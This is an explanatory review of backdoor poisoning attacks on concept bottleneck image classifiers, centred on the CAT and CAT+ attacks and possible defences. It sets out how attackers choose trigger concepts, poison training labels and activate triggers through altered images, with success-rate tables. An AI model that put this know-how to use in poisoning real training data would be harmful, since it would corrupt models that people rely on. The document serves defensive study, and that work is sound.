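# Defending concept-based image classifiers against backdoor triggers by inspecting concept activations

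## Concept bottleneck classifiers and backdoor poisoning

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is an image classifier that first predicts a list of named concepts from an image, such as "the wings are black", and then predicts the class from that list alone. A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model through its training. It makes the model output the attacker's chosen class whenever a certain trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger is usually a pattern of pixels in ordinary image classifiers. In a CBM, the attacker can also put a trigger in the list of concepts, and the defender can also inspect that list for signs of a backdoor.

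*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave the design its name and present form. Systems for recognising faces and animals had already used the idea around 2009, before end-to-end neural networks, which map pixels directly to classes, overtook them in accuracy.

### From picture to concepts to class

The first half of the model, the concept encoder g, is a large image network whose last layer has one output per concept. Koh and colleagues used 112 concepts for birds, so g maps the pixels x of a crow photograph to 112 scores. A sigmoid function turns each score into a probability, say 0.97 for "wing colour is black" and 0.02 for "wing colour is red". Rounding these probabilities gives the concept vector, a list of ones and zeros.

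The second half, the label predictor f, takes the concept vector and returns one score per species, and the model predicts the species with the highest score. For birds, Koh and colleagues made f a single linear layer, which is a table of weights with a row for each species and a column for each concept. To score "crow", f multiplies each concept value by its weight in the crow row and adds up the results, so a person can see which concepts raised or lowered the score. Some later CBMs replace the table with a small neural network, so a person can read the concepts' effects less directly.

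The whole model is f(g(x)), so f receives only the concept values from g, not the pixels. If g outputs "belly is red" for a crow, f cannot compare that value with the photograph. This separation also lets a user overwrite a wrong concept value and run f again, which Koh and colleagues call an intervention.

In practice, many CBMs pass the raw concept scores to f without rounding them to ones and zeros, so a score can carry more information than whether the concept is present.

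### Training the two halves

Each training example has three parts: a picture x, a concept vector c that somebody has supplied, and a class label y. Joint training fits g and f together by minimising

$$\sum_i \Big[\, L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

The first term is the class loss, which grows when the final answer is wrong. The second is the sum of the losses on each concept j, weighted by λ. As λ approaches zero, the concept loss stops affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary classifier with a narrow layer in the middle.

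Sequential training first fits g using only the supplied concept labels c, then fits f on the concepts that g predicts. Independent training fits g the same way but fits f on c, so f first receives g's predictions at test time.

*Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes independent training as keeping concepts closest to their human meaning but being less accurate, because f trains on true concepts and then has to work with noisy predicted ones. Joint training tends to be the most accurate but is also the most prone to leakage, where a concept score carries information about the class beyond what the concept's name suggests. On the bird data, Koh and colleagues measured class errors of 19.9% for joint training, 24.3% for sequential and 24.0% for independent, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Independent training was therefore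 no less accurate than sequential training on this data, contrary to what was expected.

How tampered concept labels affect f depends on the training mode. In independent training, f takes the altered labels directly as inputs. In the other two modes, f's inputs are g's predictions from the image, so an altered label changes them only to the extent that g learns to reproduce it.

### The two main datasets

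Most of the experiments use two image datasets. Wah, Branson and colleagues describe the first, CUB, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They collected 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and took 312 yes-or-no attributes from an online bird identification tool. The attributes fall into 28 groups (belly colour, for example, has 15 options), and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled every photograph with them.

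Researchers then trim the attribute list in different ways. Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crow photographs were labeled "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least ten species after the vote. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Deception in Explainable AI*, the main study of backdoors planted in concepts, skipped the vote, so two crow photographs could have different concept vectors. They kept 116 attributes, each present in at least 500 photographs. (They also give Koh and colleagues' count as 116, which looks like a mistake.) Labels that vary between photographs are more realistic, but they also make it easier for an attacker's changes to pass as natural disagreement.

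The second collection is Animals with Attributes (AwA), which has 37,322 images of 50 kinds of animal and 85 attributes. Lai and colleagues split it into 18,652 training and 18,670 test images and describe the attributes as annotations on each image. But ISTA (2017), the Austrian research institute that hosts the current version, supplies one row of 85 values per animal, so every zebra image has the same concept values. If the experiments used that table as it stands, the clean training set contains at most 50 distinct concept vectors, and a defender could find an altered record by looking for any example that differs from its animal's row. This shortcut would not work on CUB with per-photograph labels, so CUB is the more informative test of defences.

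### Who supplies the concept labels

Concept labels are more numerous than class labels, and Wah and colleagues warned that they also suffer more error and subjectivity. Class labels for birds can come from a field guide, but each concept label in CUB came from a single crowd worker who was not a bird expert. Some workers called a belly red where others called it rufous.

Koh and colleagues also built a concept bottleneck model that grades arthritis from knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Radiologists scored the concepts, and for most concepts only one radiologist read each x-ray.

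More recent CBMs often don't use human annotators. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) give GPT-4o a class name and a few sample photographs and ask it for concepts. A second model then scores how well each photograph matches each concept. A photograph gets a label of 1 for a concept if the concept belongs to its class and the match score exceeds 0.20.

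Lai and colleagues argue that crowd labelling and public checklists leave CBMs open to injected records. This seems right for crowd labelling, where one dishonest worker can label many photographs and nobody expects the answers to agree. The case is weaker for public checklists, because an attacker can learn from them which concepts the model will use but still needs access to the filled-in forms. With machine-made labels, the weak points would be the concept list, the matching model and the stored label file. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy and compactness on eleven datasets but did not test tampering.

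These choices now vary widely. In *What's in the Bottle?*, Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 100 CBM papers, two from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% work on images alone. Concepts come from human annotation, language or vision-language models, or patterns that an algorithm finds and a person then names. Most models use continuous concept values, and a minority use discrete values or probability distributions. Linear label predictors are by far the most common, and no training mode dominates. Lai and colleagues' main backdoor experiments cover one combination of these choices, with human-written concepts, a conventional image network as encoder, joint training and a label predictor with one hidden layer. How far their results apply to CBMs with machine-written concepts is an open question.

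### The vocabulary of backdoors

The classic backdoor uses a patch of pixels. Suppose an attacker can edit part of the AwA training set and wants the model to classify images as "sheep" on demand. The attacker pastes a small yellow square into the corner of some photographs of other animals and changes their labels to "sheep". A model trained on this data classifies normal photographs well, because most of the data is unaltered, but it also learns to associate the yellow square with "sheep". The attacker can then add the square to a photograph of a wolf to make the model classify it as "sheep".

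The square is the *trigger*, here a pixel trigger, and sheep is the *target class*. The *injection rate* is the share of training examples that the attacker has poisoned, so poisoning 933 of 18,652 images gives a rate of 5%.

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the target class once they carry the trigger. *Clean accuracy* is the model's accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. An attacker wants a high ASR and clean accuracy close to that of an unpoisoned model, since a visible drop in accuracy would prompt an investigation. In Lai and colleagues' experiments, the unpoisoned models reached 80.70% accuracy on CUB and 84.68% on AwA. Ordinary mistakes add very little to the ASR. If the CUB model's errors were spread evenly over the wrong species, the model would assign about 0.1% of the other birds' photographs to any one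 species.

The sheep example is *dirty-label poisoning* because the attacker changed the class labels as well as inserting the trigger. In *clean-label poisoning*, the attacker inserts the trigger only into examples that already belong to the target class, so every class label stays correct and an auditor comparing photographs with labels finds nothing wrong. Lai and colleagues mainly study dirty-label poisoning.

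Dirty-label poisoning can greatly enlarge the target class even at a low injection rate. Each of CUB's 200 species has about 0.5% of the photographs, so an attacker who relabels 5% of the training set to one species gives it roughly ten times as many false examples as real ones. Even a 2% rate gives it four times as many. A defender who counted photographs per class would notice the excess in a dataset as evenly balanced as CUB, but it would be easier to miss with fewer or less equal classes.

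In a CBM, the trigger can be in the concept values instead of the picture. A *concept trigger* sets certain concepts to fixed values regardless of what the bird looks like, for instance "bill is hooked" on, "belly is white" off and "tail is striped" on. Its *trigger size* is the number of concepts it sets, which is three here. CAT, an attack by Lai and colleagues, writes these values into the concept labels of the poisoned examples and leaves the photographs unchanged.

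### Why defenders looked to the concepts

Defending at the concept layer is appealing because people can read concepts more easily than pixels. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, none of which means much alone, while the CUB concept vector has 116 entries, each with a plain-English name. A person reading the vector could notice, for example, that it wrongly gives a crow a red belly. A defender would want to inspect concepts this way, correct them by hand, and tell whether a mistake arose in the encoder or the label predictor, all of which Knab and colleagues count among the main advantages of CBMs.

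An experiment by Koh and colleagues also offered some encouragement. They pasted birds onto new backgrounds, matching each species to one kind of scene in training and shuffling the pairings for the test. The ordinary network had relied on the backgrounds and misclassified 62.7% of the test birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint CBM. Their explanation is that many species share a concept like "black wings", so it appears against many backgrounds in training and the encoder is less likely to associate it with any one of them. A pixel trigger resembles such a background because it accompanies a class in training but has no real connection to it, so one might hope that the bottleneck would weaken its influence in the same way.

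That hope depends on accurate concept labels. In the background experiment, only the scenery was misleading, and the concept labels still described the bird. An attacker who edits those labels corrupts the signal that kept the encoder from relying on the background. The usual check, measuring concept accuracy on held-out data, is less reliable here because the held-out labels normally come from the same annotators. Leakage also makes concept values harder to interpret by eye, since a score for "wing colour is black" may carry information about something else. Research on CBM reliability has mostly dealt with accidental problems. For example, Knab and colleagues' discussion of robustness covers noisy annotations, perturbed inputs and shifts between training and deployment data, but does not mention backdoors.

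## How a trigger is planted in the concept labels

The main attack on the concept layer is CAT, short for concept-level backdoor attack. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2024) first described it in *CAT*, along with a variant called CAT+. The April 2026 journal version keeps the main results and adds comparisons with simpler ways of choosing a trigger.

### What the attacker can do

Lai and colleagues assume the attacker can read the whole training set but alter only a fraction of it. In each altered record, the attacker overwrites some concept labels and changes the class label to the target class, but leaves the photograph unchanged. The attacker cannot control the model's architecture, its settings or how the victim trains it.

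This attacker has more access than a dishonest crowd worker. Dirty-label poisoning changes both the concept labels and the species label, and someone who only fills in concept labels cannot change the species. Both variants also choose their trigger from statistics of the full training set, which a worker with one batch of photographs could only estimate. The threat model better fits an insider who can edit the stored label file, or an outside contributor who supplies complete records and has a public copy of the rest of the data.

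### One record before and after

Suppose the target class is the black-footed albatross and the trigger has three concepts. The attacker picks a crow at random and edits its record as in this made-up example.

| Entry | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | crow on a fence | same file |
| Wing colour is black | 1 | 1 |
| Belly colour is black | 1 | 1 |
| Wing colour is white | 0 | 0 |
| Eye colour is red | 0 | **1** |
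| Tail pattern is striped | 0 | **1** |
| Crown colour is yellow | 0 | **1** |
| Class label | American crow | **black-footed albatross** |

Every poisoned record gets the same three values. If e is the set of trigger concepts and c̃ holds their chosen values, the new concept vector is

$$(c \oplus \tilde c)_i = \begin{cases} \tilde c_i & \text{if } i \in e \\ c_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

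If a bird already has a striped tail, its entry for that concept stays 1, so a trigger of 20 concepts changes at most 20 entries and often fewer.

The attacker wants a label predictor f with f(c) = y for ordinary concept vectors and f(c ⊕ c̃) = target class for triggered ones. Both variants choose the trigger with a heuristic and rely on the victim's training to produce this predictor, rather than optimizing for it directly.

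### How CAT picks its concepts

CAT builds its trigger from concepts that have little to do with the target class. The attacker takes all the albatross records and an equal number of randomly chosen other records, then fits a logistic regression that predicts "albatross or not" from the concept values. This gives each concept a coefficient, and the concepts with the smallest absolute coefficients become the trigger. Lai and colleagues choose these concepts for stealth, reasoning that a model is less sensitive to changes in them.

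CAT then sets all of these concepts to whichever value is rarer in the dataset as a whole. Most entries in a CUB concept vector should be 0, since a bird usually has only one or two of the 15 belly colours. The trigger there would therefore set the selected concepts to 1. Hardly any real bird shows twenty unrelated concepts at once, so the poisoned records are almost the only training examples with that combination, and all of them carry the target label.

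CUB has about 59 photographs per species, so the balanced set holds at most about 118 records. The attacker estimates 116 regression coefficients from so few records that chance must partly determine which concepts come out as least relevant.

### How CAT+ picks its concepts

CAT+ works the other way round and looks for concept values that already go with the target class. Let p₀ be the share of training records that belong to the target class, and let p be that share among the records with a particular concept value. The score of that value is

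$$Z = \frac{p - p_0}{p_0(1-p_0)/p} = \frac{p\,(p-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_0)}$$

Albatrosses make up about 0.5% of CUB. If 2% of the birds with hooked bills were albatrosses, "bill is hooked = 1" would score 0.06. If the share were 4%, the score would be 0.28. Unlike an ordinary z-score, the formula doesn't account for the number of records behind the share, so a value that occurs in only a few records can score highly by chance.

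The attacker scores every concept with both possible values, adds the best-scoring concept and value to the trigger, updates the dataset, and repeats until the trigger is large enough. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2024) note in *Guarding the Gate*, a companion paper about a defence, that the resulting trigger may mix ones and zeros. On sparse data, most of the chosen values will probably still be ones, because a zero shared by nearly every bird cannot point strongly to one species.

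The published definition has a gap. Lai and colleagues compute p after writing the candidate value into the dataset, but that step changes no class labels. If the attacker wrote the value into every record, p would equal p₀ and every score would be zero. Counting the records that already have the value, as in the albatross example, makes the procedure work but leaves unclear how one round affects the next. This is hard to settle because their project page, written while the paper was under review, lists the code only as "coming soon".

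Both procedures are fast. On CUB, CAT took one or two seconds to choose a trigger, and CAT+ took about 29 seconds for 20 concepts.

### How the hidden rule gets into the model

It is not obvious that this should work. The experiments use joint training, so f never receives the edited labels directly. The poisoned photographs are unaltered and chosen at random, so they share no visual feature that g could link to the trigger.

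The image network g probably memorises the edited labels. A large image network can learn the required outputs for individual training photographs, so g can learn to output "crown colour is yellow" for that particular crow. Then f receives a triggered concept vector together with the label "albatross" and learns the rule the attacker wants. Lai and colleagues do not report how closely g reproduces the edited labels, so this explanation is an inference.

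They test the backdoor on f alone. They run g on each test photograph from outside the target class, overwrite the predicted concept values with the trigger, and pass the result to f. The attack success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can write directly into the concept layer. A real attacker can usually supply only an image, and the success rate was clearly lower when Lai and colleagues tried to activate the trigger through images.

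### Success rates without a defence

The main experiments use a pretrained ResNet-50, a standard image network, as the encoder. The target is class 0 in both datasets, CUB and AwA. The trigger sets 20 of 116 concepts on CUB and 17 of 85 on AwA. As a baseline, Lai and colleagues ran the attack with randomly chosen concepts.

| Dataset | Injection rate | ASR, random | ASR, CAT | ASR, CAT+ | Clean accuracy, CAT+ |
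|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 0% | – | – | – | 80.70% |
| CUB | 2% | 0.36% | 24.36% | 77.65% | 80.26% |
| CUB | 5% | 1.27% | 35.90% | 87.51% | 78.82% |
| CUB | 10% | 5.78% | 59.28% | 93.01% | 75.53% |
| AwA | 0% | – | – | – | 84.68% |
| AwA | 2% | 1.58% | 31.43% | 25.32% | 82.87% |
| AwA | 5% | 2.76% | 50.03% | 45.37% | 80.62% |
| AwA | 10% | 8.96% | 64.80% | 65.32% | 76.99% |

CAT+ does far better than CAT on CUB. On AwA, it does slightly worse at 2% and 5% and equally well at 10%, so the extra selection work didn't help there.

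These figures have no error bars, but a second set of runs gives some idea of how much they vary. For their defence paper, Lai and colleagues repeated both attacks at a 5% injection rate. On CUB they measured 44.66% for CAT and 89.68% for CAT+, fairly close to the first results. On AwA, CAT was at 48.24%, but CAT+ rose from 45.37% to 63.81%. The unattacked AwA model was also more accurate this time, at 90.46%, so something in the set-up had changed. Given this variation, a ten-point difference between two attacks is weak evidence that one is more effective.

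The choice of encoder also affects how well the attack works. When Lai and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network, CAT+ on CUB reached 60.27% at a 5% injection rate and 72.05% at 10%. They conclude that the attack does not depend on the encoder. It does work with both encoders, but at 5% it scored 27 points lower with the Vision Transformer, which is not surprising if the encoder has to memorise the poisoned photographs.

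The paper also derives a bound on the damage, but a defender should not rely on it. The bound limits the drop in accuracy to the injection rate multiplied by an average loss per example, so a 5% injection rate could never lower accuracy by more than five points. At that rate, however, CAT+ made the classifier assign 87.51% of birds from other classes to the target class. Accuracy on birds from those other classes was therefore at most 12.49%, compared with 78.82% on clean inputs.

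### Does the choice of concepts matter?

Lai and colleagues compared five ways of choosing 20 concepts on CUB, all with a 10% injection rate and class 0 as the target.

| Selection method | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 5.78% | 73.13% |
| Highest variance across the training set | 12.65% | 75.40% |
| CAT (smallest regression coefficients) | 59.28% | 75.03% |
| Largest gradient of the target-class loss | 76.45% | 73.90% |
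| CAT+ (correlation with the target class) | 93.01% | 75.53% |

The two best methods both pick concepts that are relevant to the target class. CAT picks irrelevant concepts instead and does worse than either, so it seems to sacrifice some success for stealth. It still beats choosing concepts at random by more than 50 points. Lai and colleagues conclude that careful selection is the critical part of the attack.

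That seems right for class 0, but they tested the baselines only on that target, and it turns out to be an unusually easy one.

### Results by target class

In another experiment, Lai and colleagues targeted 50 of the 200 CUB species in turn, taking every fourth class from 0 to 196, with 20 trigger concepts and a 10% injection rate. The success rate of CAT+ ranged from 0.03% for class 176 to 95.11% for class 52. Class 0, the target in the main results, had the second-highest rate, at 93.01%.

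Averaged over the 50 classes, CAT+ succeeded 34% of the time and CAT 31%. CAT+ beat CAT on 26 classes and lost on 24, so its large lead on class 0 is weak evidence about the other species. CAT+'s success rate passed 50% on 18 classes and 80% on only three.

An attacker who needs one particular species may well fail. For classes 4, 104, 136 and 176, neither variant reached 3%, which is below what random concepts achieved on class 0. But an attacker who will accept any wrong answer, or who can try both variants on a privately trained copy of the model, can pick a favourable case, since at least one variant passed 50% on half of the 50 classes.

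Lai and colleagues suggest that similarity between classes and the sparsity of the concepts explain the spread, but did not test either factor. The small regression sample may also contribute to the spread for CAT. Whatever the cause, a defence that works against one target class may work only because of that class, so defences need to be tested on several.

### Results by trigger size

Larger triggers generally work better, though the success rate rises very unevenly with trigger size. These are the success rates on CUB with class 0 as the target.

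| Trigger size | CAT+, 1% injected | CAT+, 5% injected | CAT+, 10% injected | CAT, 5% injected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.85% | 14.28% | 26.65% | 2.85% |
| 5 | 12.11% | 28.40% | 42.45% | 2.01% |
| 8 | 23.09% | 44.26% | 63.72% | 7.46% |
| 10 | 18.06% | 47.33% | 50.78% | 8.34% |
| 12 | 19.08% | 51.58% | 64.40% | 17.80% |
| 15 | 14.10% | 32.43% | 39.37% | 22.95% |
| 17 | 22.80% | 54.70% | 66.69% | 39.56% |
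| 20 | 57.70% | 87.51% | 93.01% | 35.90% |
| 23 | 74.76% | 91.92% | 90.65% | 26.32% |

A large trigger can make up for a small number of poisoned records. With a 23-concept trigger, CAT+ reached 74.76% at a 1% injection rate, which is about 60 photographs in CUB's standard training set. With a five-concept trigger, it needed ten times as many records to reach 42.45%.

At all six injection rates that Lai and colleagues tried, CAT+ gets weaker as the trigger grows from 12 to 15 concepts, and much stronger from 17 to 20. The same dip at 15 appears in their separate runs, where success at a 5% injection rate fell from 57.6% to 41.64%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A greedy procedure normally builds a larger trigger by adding to a smaller one, so a few particular concepts probably hurt the attack and a few others help it a great deal. If so, neutralising the right three concepts could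 weaken the attack more than neutralising ten others.

The results on AwA are even more erratic. At a 5% injection rate, CAT+ reached 41.49% with 12 concepts, 5.77% with 15 and 45.37% with 17, while CAT's figure rose steadily over the same range.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Lai and colleagues call the loss of clean accuracy marginal. This is true at a 2% injection rate on CUB, where CAT+ reduced accuracy by less than half a point. At 10%, accuracy fell by 5.2 points on CUB and 7.7 on AwA, and a developer who knew what accuracy to expect would probably investigate the drop.

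The number of trigger concepts makes almost no difference to this loss in accuracy. On CUB at a 5% injection rate, clean accuracy under CAT+ stayed between 77.49% and 78.82% for every trigger size from 2 to 23. The loss also barely depends on whether the backdoor works. Across the 50 target classes, clean accuracy stayed between 74% and 76%, while the attack's success rate ranged from near zero to 95%. The relabelled photographs, rather than the edited concepts, seem to cause the loss. A drop in accuracy may therefore alert a developer to bad class labels, but it doesn't show whether a usable trigger came with them.

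### Are fine-grained concepts easier to attack?

Lai and colleagues attribute the attack's higher success rates on CUB to the dataset's more detailed concepts. With many narrow concepts, they argue, an attacker can find a set that is irrelevant to the normal task but still works as a trigger. In AwA, changing a broad concept such as "swims" would reduce clean accuracy, so the attacker has to accept a lower success rate to avoid detection. They infer that more detailed explanations may make a model easier to attack.

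Their results give this little support. They compare CUB's 312 concepts with AwA's 85, but their CUB models used only 116. The gap also exists only for CAT+ and depends on the choice of class 0. CAT did better on AwA than on CUB at all three injection rates. At a 10% injection rate, CAT+ averaged 34% over the 50 CUB classes, whereas the two AwA classes they tried gave 65.32% and 79.13%.

The results also show no sign of the proposed mechanism. On AwA at a 5% injection rate, clean accuracy under CAT+ stayed between 80.62% and 81.29% as the trigger grew from 2 to 17 concepts, so editing more of the broad concepts did not noticeably reduce it. The two datasets also differ in the number of classes, the photographs per class and how people assigned the concept labels. Any of these differences could affect the result, and two datasets are too few to separate their effects.

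Lai and colleagues also ran the attacks on four parts of the Large-scale Attribute Dataset, each with 50 classes. The pattern there was, if anything, reversed.

| Subject | Concepts | Highest ASR | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruits | 58 | 97.22% | CAT |
| Electronics | 75 | 81.76% | CAT |
| Vehicles | 81 | 90.57% | CAT+ |
| Animals | 123 | 79.67% | CAT+ |

The fruit result came from a trigger of only eight concepts and a 5% injection rate. The paper's text gives 93.82% for CAT+ on animals, but that is the result for CAT on fruits. Only 20 photographs per class came with concept labels, and Lai and colleagues filled in the rest at random from the class averages. They used a single target class in each part and tested only one variant on fruits and one on vehicles. Because of these limits, the runs can't show that coarse concepts are more dangerous, though they show that a model with a short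 list of concepts can be very easy to attack.

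## Whether a picture can set off a concept trigger

Most published success rates were measured by overwriting the concept values that g outputs with the trigger. Lai and colleagues describe this as a controlled test of f and acknowledge that a real attacker could not do it. One exception would be an insider with permission to correct concept values, who could enter the trigger as if it were an ordinary intervention.

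Testing a defence by writing the trigger directly into the concept scores can make the defence look better or worse than it is. If the model passes unrounded scores to f, the written trigger consists of exact ones and zeros among less certain predictions such as 0.93 or 0.08. A monitor might catch the trigger only because its values are exact, then miss an image that pushes the same concepts only to 0.7. Direct writing also bypasses g, so the test cannot measure how much it helps to use an encoder that is harder to fool, or a voting defence with several encoders that one picture would have to fool at once.

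### The end-to-end test

For the journal version of their paper, Lai and colleagues also tested the attack from image to class. They trained a generator, a network that takes a photograph and returns an altered one. Its training balanced making g output the trigger values against keeping the altered photograph close to the original. They then ran the whole CUB test set through the generator and a model poisoned by CAT+ with 20 trigger concepts and a 10% injection rate.

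The attack moved 53.29% of the photographs into the target class without anyone editing the concept layer. The success rate was 93.01% when the trigger was written into the concept vector.

Two standard measures describe how much the photographs changed. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) depends on the mean squared difference between the pixels of the two images:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}}$$

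The reported 32.4 dB corresponds to a typical change of about 6 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel value. The structural similarity index (SSIM) was 0.92. It compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows of the two images, and equals 1 when they are identical. Lai and colleagues call the changes largely imperceptible, but they list image similarity among the method's current limitations in the caption under their example pictures. They report no test in which people compared the altered photographs with the originals.

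The test covers only one favourable setting. The target was presumably class 0, since the 93.01% comparison figure belongs to that class. Only one of the 50 targets tested was easier. There are no end-to-end results for lower injection rates, smaller triggers or AwA.

It is also unclear how the successful images worked. Lai and colleagues define a trigger success rate, the share of altered images for which g outputs the trigger, but do not report it. If f responded to complete triggers 93% of the time and never to partial ones, the generator must have produced a complete trigger for about 57% of the photographs. Or it might have set only 12 or 15 of the 20 concepts on most photographs, and f might have responded to these partial triggers. A monitor checking for a fixed set of 20 values would do well in the first case but poorly in the second.

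### The missing control

Lai and colleagues do not report running the altered photographs through an unpoisoned model, so the 53.29% could come from the planted backdoor, an ordinary adversarial perturbation, or both. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer, even if nobody has poisoned the model.

The generator was trained to fool the poisoned model specifically, so the attacker in this test could query or copy the trained model. In the original threat model, the attacker has only the training data. An attacker who has the trained model may not need a backdoor.

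Running the same images on a clean model would be useful but inconclusive, because the generator fitted its changes to one encoder and they might fail on another for that reason alone. A fairer control would be to train a second generator against an unpoisoned CBM, aim it at the same 20 concept values, and count how many photographs reach the target class.

The 93.01% figure also needs a control. CAT+ overwrites 20 of 116 concepts with values typical of the target class, and an unpoisoned label predictor might assign some of the resulting vectors to that class. Success with this trigger rose steeply with the injection rate, so the poisoning clearly has an effect, but Lai and colleagues don't report a result for a 0% rate. The problem should be smaller for CAT, because its trigger concepts are barely related to the target class. It succeeded only 6.89% of the time at a 1% injection rate. An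 end-to-end test with CAT would therefore have provided better evidence that an image can activate a planted rule.

### Small image changes in unpoisoned models

Work on unpoisoned CBMs suggests this concern is realistic. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-Based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2023) made small changes to images that altered the predicted concepts but not the predicted class. They tried to erase concepts the model had detected, to introduce concepts it had not, and to do both at once.

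They drew 500 random test images from each dataset and skipped those that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted badly. On CUB, they compared joint training, sequential training and a hybrid that trains g alone for the first half and then both parts together.

| Training | Targeted concepts erased | New concepts introduced | Similarity after doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 |
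| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 0.25 |
| Joint, with defence | 32% | 13% | 0.49 |
| Hybrid, with defence | 23% | 23% | 0.54 |

The third column gives the number of new concepts as a percentage of those originally present, so 33% means about ten new concepts for a bird that had 30. The similarity in the last column is the number of concepts present both before and after the attack, divided by the number present at either time. At a similarity of 0.20, two lists of 30 concepts share only ten.

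These attacks had to keep the class the same, which an attacker with a concept trigger does not have to do. But the erasure attack chose its concepts separately for each image, whereas a CAT trigger needs the same 20 values every time. The results show that concept predictions are easy to change, but they don't show how often an image could produce a particular 20-concept pattern in a clean model.

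The defence is adversarial training. Sinha and colleagues repeatedly altered each training image within a small limit to maximise g's concept errors, and trained g to still give the original concept labels. This helped most on knee x-rays, where it cut successful erasures from 62% to 5% for joint training and to 1% for the hybrid.

Adversarial training might also make it harder for an image to set off a concept trigger, but Sinha and colleagues did not test it on poisoned data. This training would not change the hidden rule in f. It also relies on the supplied concept labels, so for poisoned photographs it would train g to keep outputting the attacker's values.

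More recently, Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, measured how far a concept vector must move before the class changes. For a linear label predictor with weight rows w and class scores f, the shortest distance from a concept vector c of class y is

$$\rho = \min_{t \neq y} \frac{f_y(c) - f_t(c)}{\lVert w_y - w_t \rVert}$$

The experiments used 15 bird species and all 312 CUB attributes. In an ordinary CBM, the average distance was 0.46, less than the distance needed to flip one concept from 0 to 1. Sridhar's defence, SPECTRA, adds a training term that rewards larger distances.

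| Weight of the added term | Accuracy | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.30 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,249.58 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36,764,692 |

The abstract presents a distance above 4,200 and an accuracy loss of about two points as one result, but these figures come from different models. The model that lost about two points had a distance of 14.30, and the model that reached 4,249.58 lost more than ten points.

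The largest figures also cannot be the distances that the formula defines. Each of the 312 concept scores lies between 0 and 1, so two concept vectors can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If the nearest vector with a different class were further away than that for even one photograph, every possible concept vector would produce the same class, and the model would give every photograph that class. But the model with a reported distance of 4,249.58 correctly classified 61.6% of photographs from 15 species. Even 14.30 looks doubtful, because moving that far would take about 204 complete flips between 0 and 1.

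Sridhar argues that a model that is robust to concept changes is also robust to pixel changes. If a pixel change of size d can move the concept vector by at most L × d, then moving the vector by δ takes a pixel change of at least δ/L. The argument is correct, but the bound offers little protection if L is large, and Sridhar gives no value for L. The evidence from actual images is two albatross photographs for which the ordinary model's prediction changed and the SPECTRA model's did not.

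SPECTRA might even strengthen a backdoor, because the term it adds widens the margin around the concept vector supplied with each training record, including poisoned records. This is a guess, since Sridhar tested no poisoned data.

### Pixel triggers and concept leakage

An attacker could also plant an ordinary pixel trigger in a CBM, such as a yellow square that makes the model classify a wolf as a sheep. Since f receives only concept values, any pixel trigger that changes the class must, in principle, also change at least one of them. How easy that change is to see depends on leakage, the extra information that a concept score can carry beyond the concept it is named for.

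Suppose g scores "has hooves" at 0.04 for most wolves but at 0.09 for wolves with a yellow square. A person would read both scores as "no hooves", but f can use the difference. Small shifts like this add up over many concepts. If the square moves all 85 AwA scores by 0.05 in the direction of "sheep", and the sheep and wolf weights differ by 1 for each concept, "sheep" gains 4.25 points on "wolf". That multiplies the odds of "sheep" over "wolf" by about 70, even if every score still rounds to the same value.

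Rounding the scores before they are passed to f blocks this hidden route, because the square then has to flip at least one concept to change f's output. However, the flip may not look suspicious.

The trigger's effect on the concepts should also depend on what the attacker edits and how the victim trains the model. Suppose the attacker adds the square and changes the class label but leaves the wolf's concept labels unchanged. In joint training, the concept loss pushes g to keep predicting the wolf's concepts, while the class loss pushes the model to output "sheep". Small shifts across many concept scores would satisfy both losses, so leakage is most likely to hide the trigger in joint training. The attack should fail in independent training, because g learns that the square makes no difference to the concepts and the square never appears in f's training inputs. Sequential training falls between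 the two, because f trains on g's outputs and could learn from any incidental effect the square has on them.

If the attacker also changes the concept labels to those of a sheep, the backdoor could work in all three training modes. The encoder would learn to output a sheep's concepts for any animal with a yellow square, and an uncompromised label predictor would then predict "sheep". The concept vector would look normal for a sheep, so a defender would have to compare the concepts with the photograph to notice the problem.

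These predictions follow from the structure of CBMs, but no published experiment seems to have planted a pixel trigger in a CBM and recorded the concept values. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) argue that named concepts would make such a backdoor much easier to discover, because people can compare the concepts with the image, but they did not test this. They also wrote that no work on backdoors in CBMs existed, although the first CAT preprint had appeared in 2024.

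Baniecki and Biecek's own experiments give some reason to doubt the argument. They attacked prototype networks, which explain a decision by pointing to image patches that resemble learned examples. They fine-tuned these networks to change the predicted class when a small trigger patch appeared in a corner, while keeping the internal description of the image close to the original. On skin lesions and bone x-rays, the attack changed 75% to 91% of predictions, often without the trigger patch showing up in the explanation. Joint training of a CBM on triggered images with correct concept labels and false class labels is a similar task, since the model must change its prediction while keeping its description of the image. However, the attackers controlled the training in these experiments, and prototypes have no human-supplied labels to constrain them.

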